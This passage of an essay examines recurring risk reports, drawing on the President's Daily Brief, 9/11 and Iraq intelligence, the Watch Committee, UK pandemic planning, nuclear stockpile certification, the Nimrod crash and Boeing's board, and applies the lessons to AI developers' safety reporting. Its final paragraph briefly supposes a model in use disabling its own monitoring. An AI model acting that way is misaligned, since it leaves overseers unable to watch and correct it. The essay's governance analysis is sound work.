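To tell whether reporting has become a ritual, an outsider needs to see the reports, the questions readers asked about them and the decisions that followed. Companies rarely release any of these. A fair number are public for American intelligence agencies, because the CIA has declassified thousands of old presidential digests and official commissions have reconstructed the events around two famous failures.

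An intelligence agency writes about other people's dangerous activities and generally wants the president to read every word, whereas an AI developer writes about its own activities and may prefer that its readers lose interest. These histories are therefore better evidence about how routine affects readers and analysts than about whether an author will be candid.

### How the President's Daily Brief began

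The President's Daily Brief is a short secret digest that US intelligence agencies prepare for the president. The CIA's *The President's Daily Brief* (2015), a booklet that accompanied the first large release of these documents, traces it to the months after the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961. In an interview in the booklet, Richard Lehman, the analyst who designed the digest, recalled that events had surprised President Kennedy a couple of times because he hadn't seen the message traffic. Kennedy complained to his brother Robert, who reprimanded the president's military aide, Major General Chester Clifton. Clifton then asked the CIA for one publication containing everything worth the president's attention, preferably small enough for a breast pocket.

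Kennedy received the first issue of the President's Intelligence Checklist on 17 June 1961 and read it on the diving board at his country house in Virginia. It had seven pages and 14 short items. From then on, the CIA produced an issue every day except Sunday. In late 1964, the agency redesigned and renamed the digest in the hope of interesting Lyndon Johnson.

At first two analysts took turns writing the brief. Whoever was on duty stayed until six or seven in the evening, came back at four or five in the morning to add the latest reports, took the brief to the White House and then wrote a memo on the reaction. "It got thin very quickly," Lehman said. By Nixon's presidency the staff worked in three eight-hour shifts, and the CIA's senior officials reviewed each draft. Today a staff under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the intelligence agencies, manages the brief,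 and both the CIA and other agencies write for it.

The CIA made this effort because the president responded, not because an outside body forced it to. Kennedy praised some items, criticised others and once objected to the word "boondocks". Colin Powell, who received the brief as the country's senior military officer under the first President Bush, valued the CIA officer who delivered it at least as much as the text, because that officer could take a question anywhere in the agency within a day. The brief also influenced people who had no part in writing it. Former senator Charles Robb, who co-chaired a commission on intelligence about Iraq, told reporters that senior officials read it only to learn what would "drive the president's schedule" that day, according to UPI (2005). This is an example of two of the four ways a report can shift attention, anticipation and response, which both depend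 on an important reader.

The CIA kept producing the digest even when its reader lost interest. Lehman's colleagues realized that Johnson wasn't reading it, so they tried a different size and shape each day for about a week and moved delivery to the evening, but never quite found what he liked. When Richard Nixon was president-elect, a CIA officer gave each day's brief to Nixon's secretary in a sealed envelope, and got them all back unopened at the end of the transition. This fits the earlier guess that staffing outlasts the other effects of a report, though the CIA also had good reason to continue, because a president might start reading again the next day.

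Under Eisenhower, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, every Friday. Analysts rehearsed for the briefing on Wednesday and Thursday evenings. Lehman recalled that Dulles sometimes watched baseball during the rehearsals, and that he tended to accept or reject written briefings by their weight, without reading them. The council set its own agenda months ahead, which could draw its attention away from a crisis. Lehman recalled one meeting that newspapers expected to deal with a looming war in the Taiwan Strait. The council instead discussed a paper on policy toward Italy that had been six months in preparation.

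### The item of 6 August 2001

By early August 2001, the President's Daily Brief had carried 35 items that year about Usama Bin Ladin or his organisation, al Qaeda. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, reprints the 36th, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", and describes what happened to it. Each brief held six to eight articles, so if it still came out six days a week, these items made up about 3% of what President George W. Bush had received in it since his inauguration.

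The CIA decided to write the item after Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. Two of the analysts involved saw it as a chance to convey that the danger at home was current and serious. It was the first item that year devoted to a possible attack inside the country.

Most of the text was history, including Bin Ladin's statements from 1997 and 1998 and the arrest of a man who had planned to attack Los Angeles airport. It mentioned a 1998 report, which the CIA could not corroborate, that Bin Ladin wanted to hijack an aircraft to win the release of prisoners. It also described recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York and said the FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations that it considered related to Bin Ladin.

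Bush told the commission that the item was historical in nature and that he had found the 70 investigations heartening. Neither the National Security Council nor its counterterrorism group met to discuss the item. The commission found no sign that the president and his top advisers discussed a possible attack inside the United States again before 11 September. The next day's digest for a wider group of officials had the same title but left out the hijacking report, the surveillance in New York and the FBI investigations. The attorney general, the head of the FBI and Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, received this version instead of the president's.

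The commission's evidence only weakly supports the idea that 35 earlier warnings had made everyone less alert, because the same stream of warnings led to a great deal of action abroad. That summer the government closed its embassy in Yemen, put troops in six countries on the highest alert and started operations against al Qaeda cells with the help of some 20 countries. But the commission concluded that the domestic agencies "never mobilized". Clarke's group met several of them on 5 July, but the briefing concentrated on threats overseas, and those present understood that they could not send warnings to their field offices. An immigration official asked for a summary to share with colleagues but never received one.

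The commission's explanation is that agencies working overseas had experience of such threats and a "playbook" for responding, while domestic agencies had no plan and nobody told them to make one. Repeated reports in the brief may also have narrowed officials' idea of where Bin Ladin would strike, even as they kept attention on him. So many reports had concerned targets abroad that when a new one named no place, officials presumed it meant abroad again.

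Hindsight makes the item look clearer than it was. The threat reports of that summer contained few specifics, and the commission could not say whether they concerned the September plot. The case does show fairly well that a warning needs a recipient who has already decided how to respond to one. The officials who receive AI developers' confidential summaries would face the same difficulty if nobody had decided beforehand what should happen after a worrying summary.

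### How headlines and repetition distorted the picture of Iraq

The President's Daily Brief overstated the threat from Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Intelligence agencies had wrongly judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted a nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Judge Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb examined the error and reported in March 2005. It compared the brief's daily items with the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a 90-page joint assessment by all the agencies.

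The commission found the daily reports "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the estimate, which was itself badly wrong. Later that year, the White House (2005) quoted that passage and the commission's view that the intelligence in the two was not "markedly different". The two findings are compatible because the daily reports rested on much the same evidence as the estimate but made it sound stronger.

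The format caused part of the distortion. Items are short, and writers tend to cut the doubts first. The commission, which saw only a limited selection of the articles on Iraq, found some that did not indicate how uncertain their judgements were. Some titles were more alarming than their text. Some items attributed a claim to several sources when it rested very heavily on one, and others used information from a source months after an official notice had identified him as a fabricator.

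When a senior official asked a question about an item, the answer often appeared as another item, which went to the other readers too. One official's questions could therefore produce a run of articles, and colleagues who saw them might conclude that the subject was becoming more urgent. The commission described a "drumbeat of repetition" that left an impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

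A reader who mistakes several items from one source for independent evidence can become far too confident, even if each item is fairly worded. As a hypothetical example, suppose an official starts at even odds that a weapons programme exists, and a source's report is three times as likely if it does exist as if it doesn't. The report should move the official to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. If five items over five weeks rest on that one source and the official treats them as independent, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243 to 1, which is more than 99%.

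In a recurring series, the recipient's questions also shape later reports, and the author can easily end up writing about whatever interested the reader last time. This complicates the idea that a good recipient asks questions. The commission wanted each item to reflect disagreements among the agencies, and it suggested replacing the headlines with plain labels of two or three words. It did not think that greater length would solve the problem. The estimate was almost twice as long as usual, and the commission thought its length suggested that evidence was plentiful and encouraged people to read only the summary.

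The commission also looked at the separate terrorism reports that reached the president after 2001 and found them full of trivia. Agencies passed details upward partly so that nobody could later accuse them of ignoring something. One official complained that they were preparing for the next 9/11 commission instead of the next 9/11. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts this kind of defensive file, although here the intended reader was a future investigator.

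### The Watch Committee's weekly report

The nearest historical match to a recurring report on catastrophic risk is probably the Watch Committee's report, which few people outside government ever read. US intelligence agencies set up the joint committee after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, to look for signs that the Soviet Union or its allies were preparing to attack. It met every week for 25 years. *Warning Intelligence*, a 1987 monograph by Cynthia Grabo, describes the system from inside. Grabo was a senior researcher and writer for the committee throughout its existence.

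Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators* describes the committee's weekly cycle. From Friday to Monday, staff at the committee's National Indications Center and in each agency screened incoming information. On Tuesday each agency held a preparatory meeting. On Wednesday morning the committee reviewed the evidence for two or three hours and drafted its conclusion during the meeting. That afternoon, members cleared the wording with their chiefs on the United States Intelligence Board. Analysts checked the supporting text on Thursday. The printed report went out on Friday, and the cycle began again.

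The reports could look monotonous. The United States Intelligence Board's *Watch Report* (1963) of 24 December, number 696, concluded in a single sentence that no Communist country "intends to initiate direct military action" in the immediate future. The Board's *Combined Watch Report* (1974) of 17 October said the committee expected "no military attack" on the United States or on American troops abroad in the near future. The Board's *Draft Watch Report* (1975), from early February, opened with the same words as the October report. It was number 1276, which is 580 reports after the 1963 one in 580 weeks, so the committee seems hardly ever to have missed a week.

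These three reports can't show exactly when or why the wording settled, but the procedure is a likely reason. Several agencies had to agree on the conclusion, and any new phrase would have needed fresh consent from all of them, whereas last week's sentence already had it. The CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), an internal memo on the committee's replacement, mentions much past criticism of a "least common denominator approach". It adds that various studies had criticized the committee over the years and that it "had never really changed its way of doing business". The directors of the US nuclear weapons laboratories avoid the least common denominator problem in their yearly letters to the president because each signs a separate one.

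Reports that repeat the same opening sentence can still reflect careful analysis. In October 1974 and February 1975 the sentence was correct, and a careful committee would have reached the same conclusion in most weeks of the Cold War. The text below it did vary. The February draft, for example, considered whether fighting might resume in the Middle East and judged that neither side would start it in the immediate future. But after a few hundred reports, many readers presumably stopped at the first line and would have missed such judgments.

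The routine preserved several useful capabilities, the most concrete of which was speed. Patton argued that the weekly debates, even over minor points, had accustomed the agencies to reaching joint conclusions, so they could do it very quickly in a crisis. Conclusions sometimes reached the White House less than an hour after the committee was summoned, which would have been difficult for people who had never worked together.

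The committee also kept specialists employed. The centre had a staff of 25, and its officers listed the steps the Soviets would need to take before a war, then watched for them. Patton even hoped to write lists of things for travellers to look for from train windows. He found that officers with this job became "enthusiasts, if not zealots". Grabo worked on the subject long enough to write the textbook from which later analysts learned it, and *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) condensed that textbook for the public. A series of temporary crisis teams probably would not have given anyone the time to acquire that knowledge.

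Long-serving analysts could still grow used to gradual change. Davis warned in *A Watchman for All Seasons* that last year's abnormal activity tends to become this year's norm. Before 1967, for instance, the Soviets did not keep surface warships in the Mediterranean year-round. A few years later a squadron was always there, and analysts had to treat its presence as ordinary. The same could easily happen to a developer's risk staff if the company gives its AI agents slightly wider permissions every quarter, because no single report will contain anything startling.

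Davis also recalled that analysts had warned about North Korea repeatedly in the year before June 1950. Earlier troop movements had always turned out to be preparations for manoeuvres, which made the preparations for the invasion hard to recognise. Davis still thought the warning effort was worthwhile. Several weeks before Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the warning staff judged that they were militarily ready to do so if the Kremlin thought it necessary, and Davis called the hours spent on that judgement a reasonably inexpensive insurance policy. It was a modest success, because the staff judged that the troops were ready to invade but not whether they would, which would have been much more useful to know.

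Even the insiders who wanted reform wanted to keep the routine, and they told the CIA that some joint mechanism should survive as "a discipline to prod existing community offices". In March 1975 a staff of ten analysts took over, with instructions to issue warnings when events justified them and a plan to write a monthly report that recorded major disagreements. At about the same time the agencies introduced Alert Memoranda, which they issued only when a crisis seemed possible. After the administration changed following the 1976 election, they issued none for more than two years. Reports triggered by events can lapse like this without anyone missing a deadline, which is probably the best practical argument for requiring reports on a schedule.

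### Yearly assessments and the pandemic of 2020

The heads of the US intelligence agencies also give Congress a public threat assessment, normally once a year. In January 2019 the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, told senators that the United States and the world would remain vulnerable to the next flu pandemic or another large outbreak of contagious disease. Earlier assessments had included similar warnings, but the government still had not prepared adequately when the COVID-19 pandemic began a year later.

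US intelligence agencies published no yearly threat assessment in 2020, when one would have been unusually interesting. Until then the report had been a custom that officials could drop in an awkward year, but at the end of 2020 Congress made it a legal duty. The law ensures that the report is produced and creates an occasion for questions, but it doesn't determine what anyone talks about. In the March 2026 assessment, the agencies judged that China was not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) noted that the public version gave little of the reasoning. At the Senate hearing on the report, officials largely ignored its China content and spent much of their time sidestepping questions about whether Iran had posed an imminent nuclear threat, which was President Trump's justification for a war that had already begun.

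The British government first published its National Risk Register in 2008, as the public version of a secret assessment of emergencies that might strike the country, and has updated it every few years. Pandemic influenza was near the top from the start. The 2017 edition estimated that a flu pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It listed "emerging infectious diseases" as a separate risk that could make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. Covid-19 was an emerging infectious disease, but its death toll was on the scale the register had given for a flu pandemic.

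The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza. It focused on coping with the effects of a disease whose spread was assumed to be inevitable, and paid too little attention to stopping the spread. In October 2016 officials rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in an exercise named Cygnus. Earlier that year, in a much less prominent exercise named Alice, health officials had worked through an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by another coronavirus. The exercise showed that contact tracing and quarantine needed work, but the government had done too little of it by 2020.

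The register did hold attention. Civil servants kept pandemics on the list for over a decade, wrote plans and held exercises. But officials settled on a particular scenario early, and each new edition gave them a reason to refine it instead of asking what else might happen. This resembles the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe. The same document listed the neglected scenario separately, with a low number beside it that almost nobody had cause to revisit.

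A developer's framework could produce the same error. It might, for example, list biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as separate categories, each with a threshold and a test. Staff who report on those categories every quarter will probably become very good at the tests, but they may be slow to notice a danger that falls between two categories.

### The complaint that daily reporting crowds out longer analysis

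Intelligence officers have long complained that writing short reports takes up the time of people who could do deeper work. The Silberman-Robb commission described an intelligence community overwhelmed by demands for current information. It also feared that the emphasis on daily products was drawing analysts away from long-term research and reducing the expertise they would need for it.

Grabo argued from experience that most crises have roots that go back months or years, and that an analyst who has tracked the early signs usually understands a new crisis better than an officer who has just come on shift. During a crisis, analysts who write current reports have to read everything that arrives, write more, attend more meetings and answer more questions. Grabo therefore wanted some analysts whose only job was to study warning signs continuously and in depth, without the constant demand for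 current reports.

According to the CIA's own figures, the Soviet Union featured in 80% of the presidential digests between 1961 and 1977, Vietnam in 70%, China in 57% and Iran in 7.4%. The Iranian revolution, which Grabo later listed among the upheavals that officials expected intelligence to foresee, came two years after that period. Iran's low figure suggests that a daily report follows the reader's present worries. It doesn't show that the digest crowded out work on Iran, because analysts may have studied the country closely without finding much that a president needed to read. But an agency that measured itself mainly by what got into the digest would do little work on quiet countries.

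Defenders of the routine can point to Patton's one-hour conclusions and to Powell's briefer, who could get an answer from anywhere in the agency because the channel was used every day. They can also point to Lehman's experience with the Dulles briefings. The officer in charge had treated each week as an emergency, and the analysts dreaded contributing. When Lehman stood in and treated it as an ordinary task, with a sense of humour, the work went more smoothly and the briefings still got done.

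Neither side has offered measurements, such as a comparison of the hours analysts spent on daily items with the number and quality of the long studies they wrote. The argument rests instead on the testimony of people who worked in the system and often had a stake in its design. The two positions are also more compatible than they seem, because Grabo wanted only some analysts kept free of daily deadlines and was happy for others to meet them. The conflict is sharpest in a small organisation, where the same few people have to write the report and do the research. A risk team at an AI company is much closer to that size than the CIA was, so a quarterly deadline is safer than a weekly one.

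### What the archives can show

The released digests are good evidence of what analysts told presidents, how often and in what words, but much weaker evidence of what happened next. Lehman's colleagues wrote memos on how the White House reacted, but a president's offhand remark to an adviser usually went unrecorded. The text of the digests also has gaps. The CIA's *The President's Intelligence Checklist* (1963) for 11 June, for example, is a "sanitized copy" from which censors have removed material.

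Important subjects could also be left out of the digest. Lehman recalled that the Checklist "didn't include a word" about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, because there was no point in summarising what Kennedy already knew. Lehman was speaking more than 35 years later and may have exaggerated, but if he was even roughly right, counting Checklist items would greatly understate Kennedy's attention to the crisis.

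Interviews fill some of the gaps but introduce bias. David Priess, a former CIA officer who had delivered the daily brief, interviewed the living former presidents and many of their advisers for *The President's Book of Secrets* (2016). They can describe how they used the brief, information that no archive can provide, but few of the brief's intended readers would want to tell an interviewer that they had ignored it. The CIA's booklet has a similar weakness, because the agency is not a neutral judge when it calls the brief arguably the most influential intelligence product in daily use.

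The most serious bias is in which episodes people investigate. The United States set up commissions on the September 2001 attacks and on Iraq because things had gone badly wrong, and Britain set up its inquiry after a pandemic. No commission has examined a case in which an official read an item, made a telephone call and prevented something. As Grabo wrote, "A non-event attracts no attention", and it is rarely possible to prove that a forecast averted a disaster. Ignored or misleading reports will therefore look almost universal among well-known failures, however common they really are.

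Successes do sometimes come to light. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes how American and British intelligence services warned their governments of Russia's attack on Ukraine three months ahead. People can recognise that warning as correct partly because the war still happened. Hardly anyone remembers a possible success from the summer of 2001, when the 9/11 Commission thought the operations abroad might have averted attacks on two or three American embassies. If they did, the same series of reports that failed badly at home had saved lives overseas a few weeks earlier.

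A fairer test would pick digest issues at random from the roughly 4,000 documents in the CIA's collection and trace what each item led to. Most items probably couldn't be traced for more than a day or two, because they would lead to a conversation that nobody recorded.

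## Audits and accident inquiries into engineers' safety reports

Engineers who write safety reports are in much the same position as an AI developer, because they assess something their own organisation built or operates, and an alarming conclusion would cost the organisation money. Investigators can also examine some of these reports more thoroughly than anyone can examine a presidential digest, by reading drafts, emails and minutes and interviewing the people who signed.

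This section covers US nuclear warheads, a British military aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX. Only the warheads had a recurring risk report on the danger in question. Regulations required a safety assessment for the British aircraft, but the people who wrote it treated it as a one-off task. Boeing's directors received a yearly risk report that left out aircraft safety.

### The yearly assessment of US nuclear weapons

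The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992 and so lost an important way of checking that they worked. In 1995 President Clinton announced support for a treaty banning such tests and ordered a yearly report on whether the weapons were still safe and reliable. He said that if a report led the secretaries of energy and defense to advise that a test was critical to confidence in a weapon, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty after consulting Congress. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the reports continued, and in 2002 Congress required them by law.

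The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described the 2005 and 2006 cycles in *Nuclear Weapons* (2007). Each cycle took about 14 months, so a new one began before the last had finished:

1. Technical staff at the three weapons laboratories wrote a report on each of the nine weapon types, circulating three to five drafts to other laboratories and officials.
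2. A "red team" at each laboratory, with experts drawn from all three, challenged those reports and gave its findings to the laboratory's director.
3. Each director wrote an individual assessment, due by 1 December, which had to state whether a nuclear test was necessary. The commander of US nuclear forces wrote a separate one.
4. The secretaries of energy and defense signed a joint letter and sent it to the president by 1 March with the four assessments, which the law forbade them to alter. The president had until 15 March to forward everything to Congress.

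Red team members had the unusual freedom to interview laboratory employees without telling management first, and some were retired and so had less to fear from annoying a director. But the teams had no budget of their own and could not run experiments, so when they found a weak argument in the evidence, they could not collect the measurement that would settle the matter. Los Alamos shared its red team's findings only with the director and senior weapons managers, while the other two laboratories let more of their staff see the findings.

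The main conclusion hardly varied. By July 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007), the secretaries had certified the stockpile for 11 years without a nuclear test. Repeated conclusions are only weak evidence that the assessments had become a ritual, and the laboratories' method gave readers more informative figures to follow. For each factor critical to a weapon's performance, staff estimated a margin M, the distance from the point of failure, and the uncertainty U in that margin. They wanted M to be sufficiently larger than U. If M fell from 10 to 8 in a year while U rose from 4 to 5, the ratio of M to U would drop from 2.5 to 1.6. An attentive reader would want to know why, even if the conclusion was still that no test was needed. The reliability of these figures depended on the method, which the laboratories had begun developing in 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006)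 concluded that officials needed to refine the method and manage it better.

The yearly reports mostly summarised surveillance work that would have happened anyway. Every year technicians dismantled randomly chosen weapons from the stockpile and tested the parts, under a maintenance programme that dated from 1993, two years before Clinton's order. Officials tracked the results in separate quarterly reports. The yearly reports did list overdue tests and attributed some of the delay to limits at the Pantex plant in Texas. But reporting the backlog to the president evidently did not clear it quickly, because the Energy Department's inspector general was still publishing a follow-up audit on surveillance testing in October 2006.

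The process did create some other work, since people had to assemble the red teams and answer their questions. The nuclear commander's advisers also held a week-long conference each June, the only time all the organisations involved discussed each weapon together at a technical level. One defence official told GAO that this collaboration was a benefit completely separate from the written reports. When participants raised concerns about military support for flight tests, the council that coordinates the two departments told officials to find out whether their agencies could support changes to the requirements. In the terms used earlier, the duty was fairly good at gathering and produced at least one small response.

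Laboratory officials doubted that the council's executive summary, which took more than five months to write, added much. Congressional staff and a former White House official said it helped them spot issues and compare conclusions between years. The 2005 summary, for example, recorded that the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate. The law's ban on altering the directors' reports presumably made the summary more useful, since readers could check it against them. Before signing, the energy secretary received an extensive briefing from senior officials and all three directors, while the defense secretary had no formal briefing and relied on staff to raise any problems.

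Officials told GAO that if a weapon developed a fault that only a nuclear test could resolve, they would notify the president at once rather than wait for the yearly package. The yearly schedule kept people looking for problems, and officials had a separate way to report urgent ones. California's law is an attempt at roughly the same combination, with quarterly summaries and 15-day incident reports.

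### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed and touched a very hot pipe, in a compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system. The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate the wider causes, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

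Much of the review concerns the Nimrod's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. British regulations required one for military aircraft from September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

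In the executive summary, which a training company has republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved treated it as paperwork because they widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. That record was evidence only about the aircraft's earlier condition, which had changed. Engineers had added a hot-air duct in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989, and by the early 2000s the aircraft were old and in heavy use over Iraq and Afghanistan.

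BAE had listed the fatal danger as Hazard H73, a fire involving the hot duct. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's staff gave the impression that they had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards they had left open. The ministry's project team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives signed without reading any of them. The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader, George Baber, later told an inquest that the team had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable" and that people had made mistakes in the hazard assessment.

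In November 2004, about four months before the safety case was complete, the added duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the incident should have been a "wake up call". An author who already believed the aircraft was safe would see the rupture as a repair job, but one using the safety case to find out whether it was safe would surely have gone back to H73.

The chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes where managers' attention went instead. In 1998 a review team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do the same work with far fewer people, and had called for "highly attentive" management. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry then told its logistics organisation to cut costs by 20% in about five years, and reorganised it repeatedly. Haddon-Cave concluded that the cuts and reorganisation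 had preoccupied Baber and a colleague, so they gave the safety case less personal attention than they should have. A former senior officer recalled that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. The duty to produce a safety case had been in force for two years by then, and it got the document produced on a reasonable schedule, but managers gave priority to the cost target because their careers depended on it.

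BAE objected that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", in a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The objection has some merit, since most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could recover it, and only a probable source of the fuel is known. But it does little to defend the safety case, because however the fuel escaped, BAE had left the hazard open and the ministry had then rated it tolerable.

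*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) extended the criticism to military safety cases in general. Consultants who had sometimes never seen the equipment wrote them at great length, partly to justify their fees. They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and they argued that a system was safe when they should have asked what could make it unsafe. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. No one at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write its safety case, and very few people there knew that it existed.

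Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases during his inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London. One railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write them was "completely ineffective". Military safety cases went wrong in the same way a few years later, so publishing the lesson was evidently not enough to prevent the same mistake.

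Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the military to keep them in another form. The review recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that their writers would not start by assuming the aircraft was safe. It also recommended a single concise document for the whole life of each aircraft, written in-house with a major role for the people who fly and maintain it. But consultants' fees for the Nimrod's second safety case, the first attempt to put things right, exceeded £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. *MASSC Issue 3*, later guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator set up after the review, is closer to what Haddon-Cave wanted. It makes the operator, "who understands the system", responsible for identifying and managing risks.

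### Boeing's directors and the duty to have a reporting system

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts can hold directors personally liable for ignoring a company's central risks. Under the Caremark rule, named after a 1996 case, directors breach their duty if they utterly fail to set up a system for reporting such risks to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders rarely win, because they have to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, not just that they tried and did badly. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so the duty applies to their directors.

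For a long time most of these cases concerned financial wrongdoing, but the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned food safety at the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three customers had died after its products spread listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and in 2015 the company recalled everything it sold. The court let the shareholders' claim go ahead because they had fairly alleged that no board committee dealt with food safety, that management did not have to report on it regularly, and that the board had no schedule for considering it, "such as quarterly or biannually". They also alleged that managers had passed on favourable information and kept back worse reports. The ruling does not strictly require recurring reports to directors, but a company whose product can kill people would be unwise to go without them.

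Two years later a judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing. 737 MAX aircraft had crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board, after software responding to a single faulty sensor pushed the nose down. Shareholders sued the directors. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, allowed their main claim to proceed but dismissed their claims against Boeing's officers and over the departing chief executive's pay. Because this was a ruling on the pleadings, Zurn had to accept the shareholders' specific allegations as true and draw reasonable inferences in their favour. What follows is therefore their account, which they supported with board documents.

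Boeing's directors received several kinds of risk report, but aircraft safety was not a regular item at board meetings. A yearly process called Enterprise Risk Visibility gave them a "comprehensive view of key Boeing Risks" collected from all parts of the business, but it concentrated on production and finance. The chief compliance officer also reported to the board's audit committee, and the chief executive sent the directors a monthly summary. Safety concerns from engineers and other employees went to an internal Safety Review Board, run by middle managers, which had no way of reporting to the directors. In December 2018, six weeks after the first 737 MAX crash, the compliance officer's update still did not list product safety as a risk.

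In 2014 Boeing also gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a formal safety assessment, produced by its engineers, of what would happen if the new software failed. In 2016 Boeing changed the software so that it could activate at low speeds, but never updated the assessment. In a later internal analysis, Boeing found that a failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but assumed that pilots would respond within four. A yearly review might have caught the outdated assessment, but only if the review's author knew about the change and had a reason to mention it.

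After the first crash, the directors waited to hear from management. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to them about it a week later, telling them in half a page that the fleet was safe and not mentioning the software. Their first conference call, on 23 November, was optional. By then Boeing's own analysts, like the FAA, had found an unacceptably high risk of catastrophic failure unless the company changed the software, but Muilenburg did not tell the directors. Zurn emphasised that the directors had neither asked for safety reports nor expected any. She did not count occasional messages sent at management's discretion, or slides that called safety an "enduring value", as a reporting system.

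Boeing's board created a committee for aircraft safety in April 2019. By late 2019 Muilenburg was receiving detailed weekly reports of safety issues that rank-and-file engineers had discussed. He eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash. This is some of the most direct testimony in these cases that a regular report could have changed a decision, but it comes from an executive with an obvious interest in blaming a lack of information.

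The ruling gives directors reason to ask for safety reports and to keep tidy records, but a board can easily do the second without the first. The law firm Weil (2021) pointed out to clients that the judge found it reasonable to infer that helpful information missing from Boeing's documents "does not exist". *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), a summary of the firm's advice on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes documenting oversight as "perhaps even more important for litigation purposes" than the oversight itself. This incentive fits Meyer and Rowan's argument. A quarterly safety slide and a written record that directors discussed it might defeat a lawsuit, even if the discussion took two minutes.

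No trial ever tested the allegations, because the case ended in a settlement of $237.5 million, as JD Supra reported.

### Author, challenger and recipient

| | Nuclear stockpile | Nimrod | Boeing before April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Laboratory directors, each reporting individually | The manufacturer, then a ministry project team | Compliance and audit staff, from business units' reports |
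| Challenger | Red teams with free access to staff but no budget | An adviser who signed without reading the reports | Nobody, on aircraft safety |
| Recipient | The president and Congress, through two secretaries | The project team, which also wrote the last phase | Directors, who did not ask about aircraft safety |
| Question | Does any weapon need a nuclear test? | Is the aircraft safe? | What are the company's main risks? |

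On paper, the Nimrod's safety case had independent review. QinetiQ was a separate company with an official role as adviser, and in that sense was more independent than a red team made up of the laboratories' own experts. The red teams were better placed because they understood the weapons, could question anyone they liked and had to produce findings that the directors then had to summarise for the president, whereas QinetiQ only had to provide a signature. A law that requires only "independent review" could easily lead to reviews like QinetiQ's.

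People close to the work knew it well, but some also had a stake in what the reports concluded. BAE knew the Nimrod's design but had an interest in declaring the contract finished. The crews and mechanics at the base knew how the aircraft behaved after 30 years and had the greatest personal interest in its safety, but nobody consulted them. The laboratory directors also had a stake, since alarming findings might bring their laboratories money. Officials evidently saw this risk, because they instructed staff not to use the technical reports to lobby for particular upgrades or facilities.

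The wording of the question may matter as much as who answers it. The nuclear directors had to answer a specific question, and everybody knew roughly what would follow if the answer was yes. America's domestic agencies had no plan of that kind in the summer of 2001. Boeing's yearly process covered risks in general, and managers under pressure to deliver aircraft reported risks to deliveries. A developer could similarly devote much of its quarterly summary to legal and reputational risks from internal use. A narrower question, such as whether any model now in use could disable its own monitoring, would make it much harder to write about the wrong risks.

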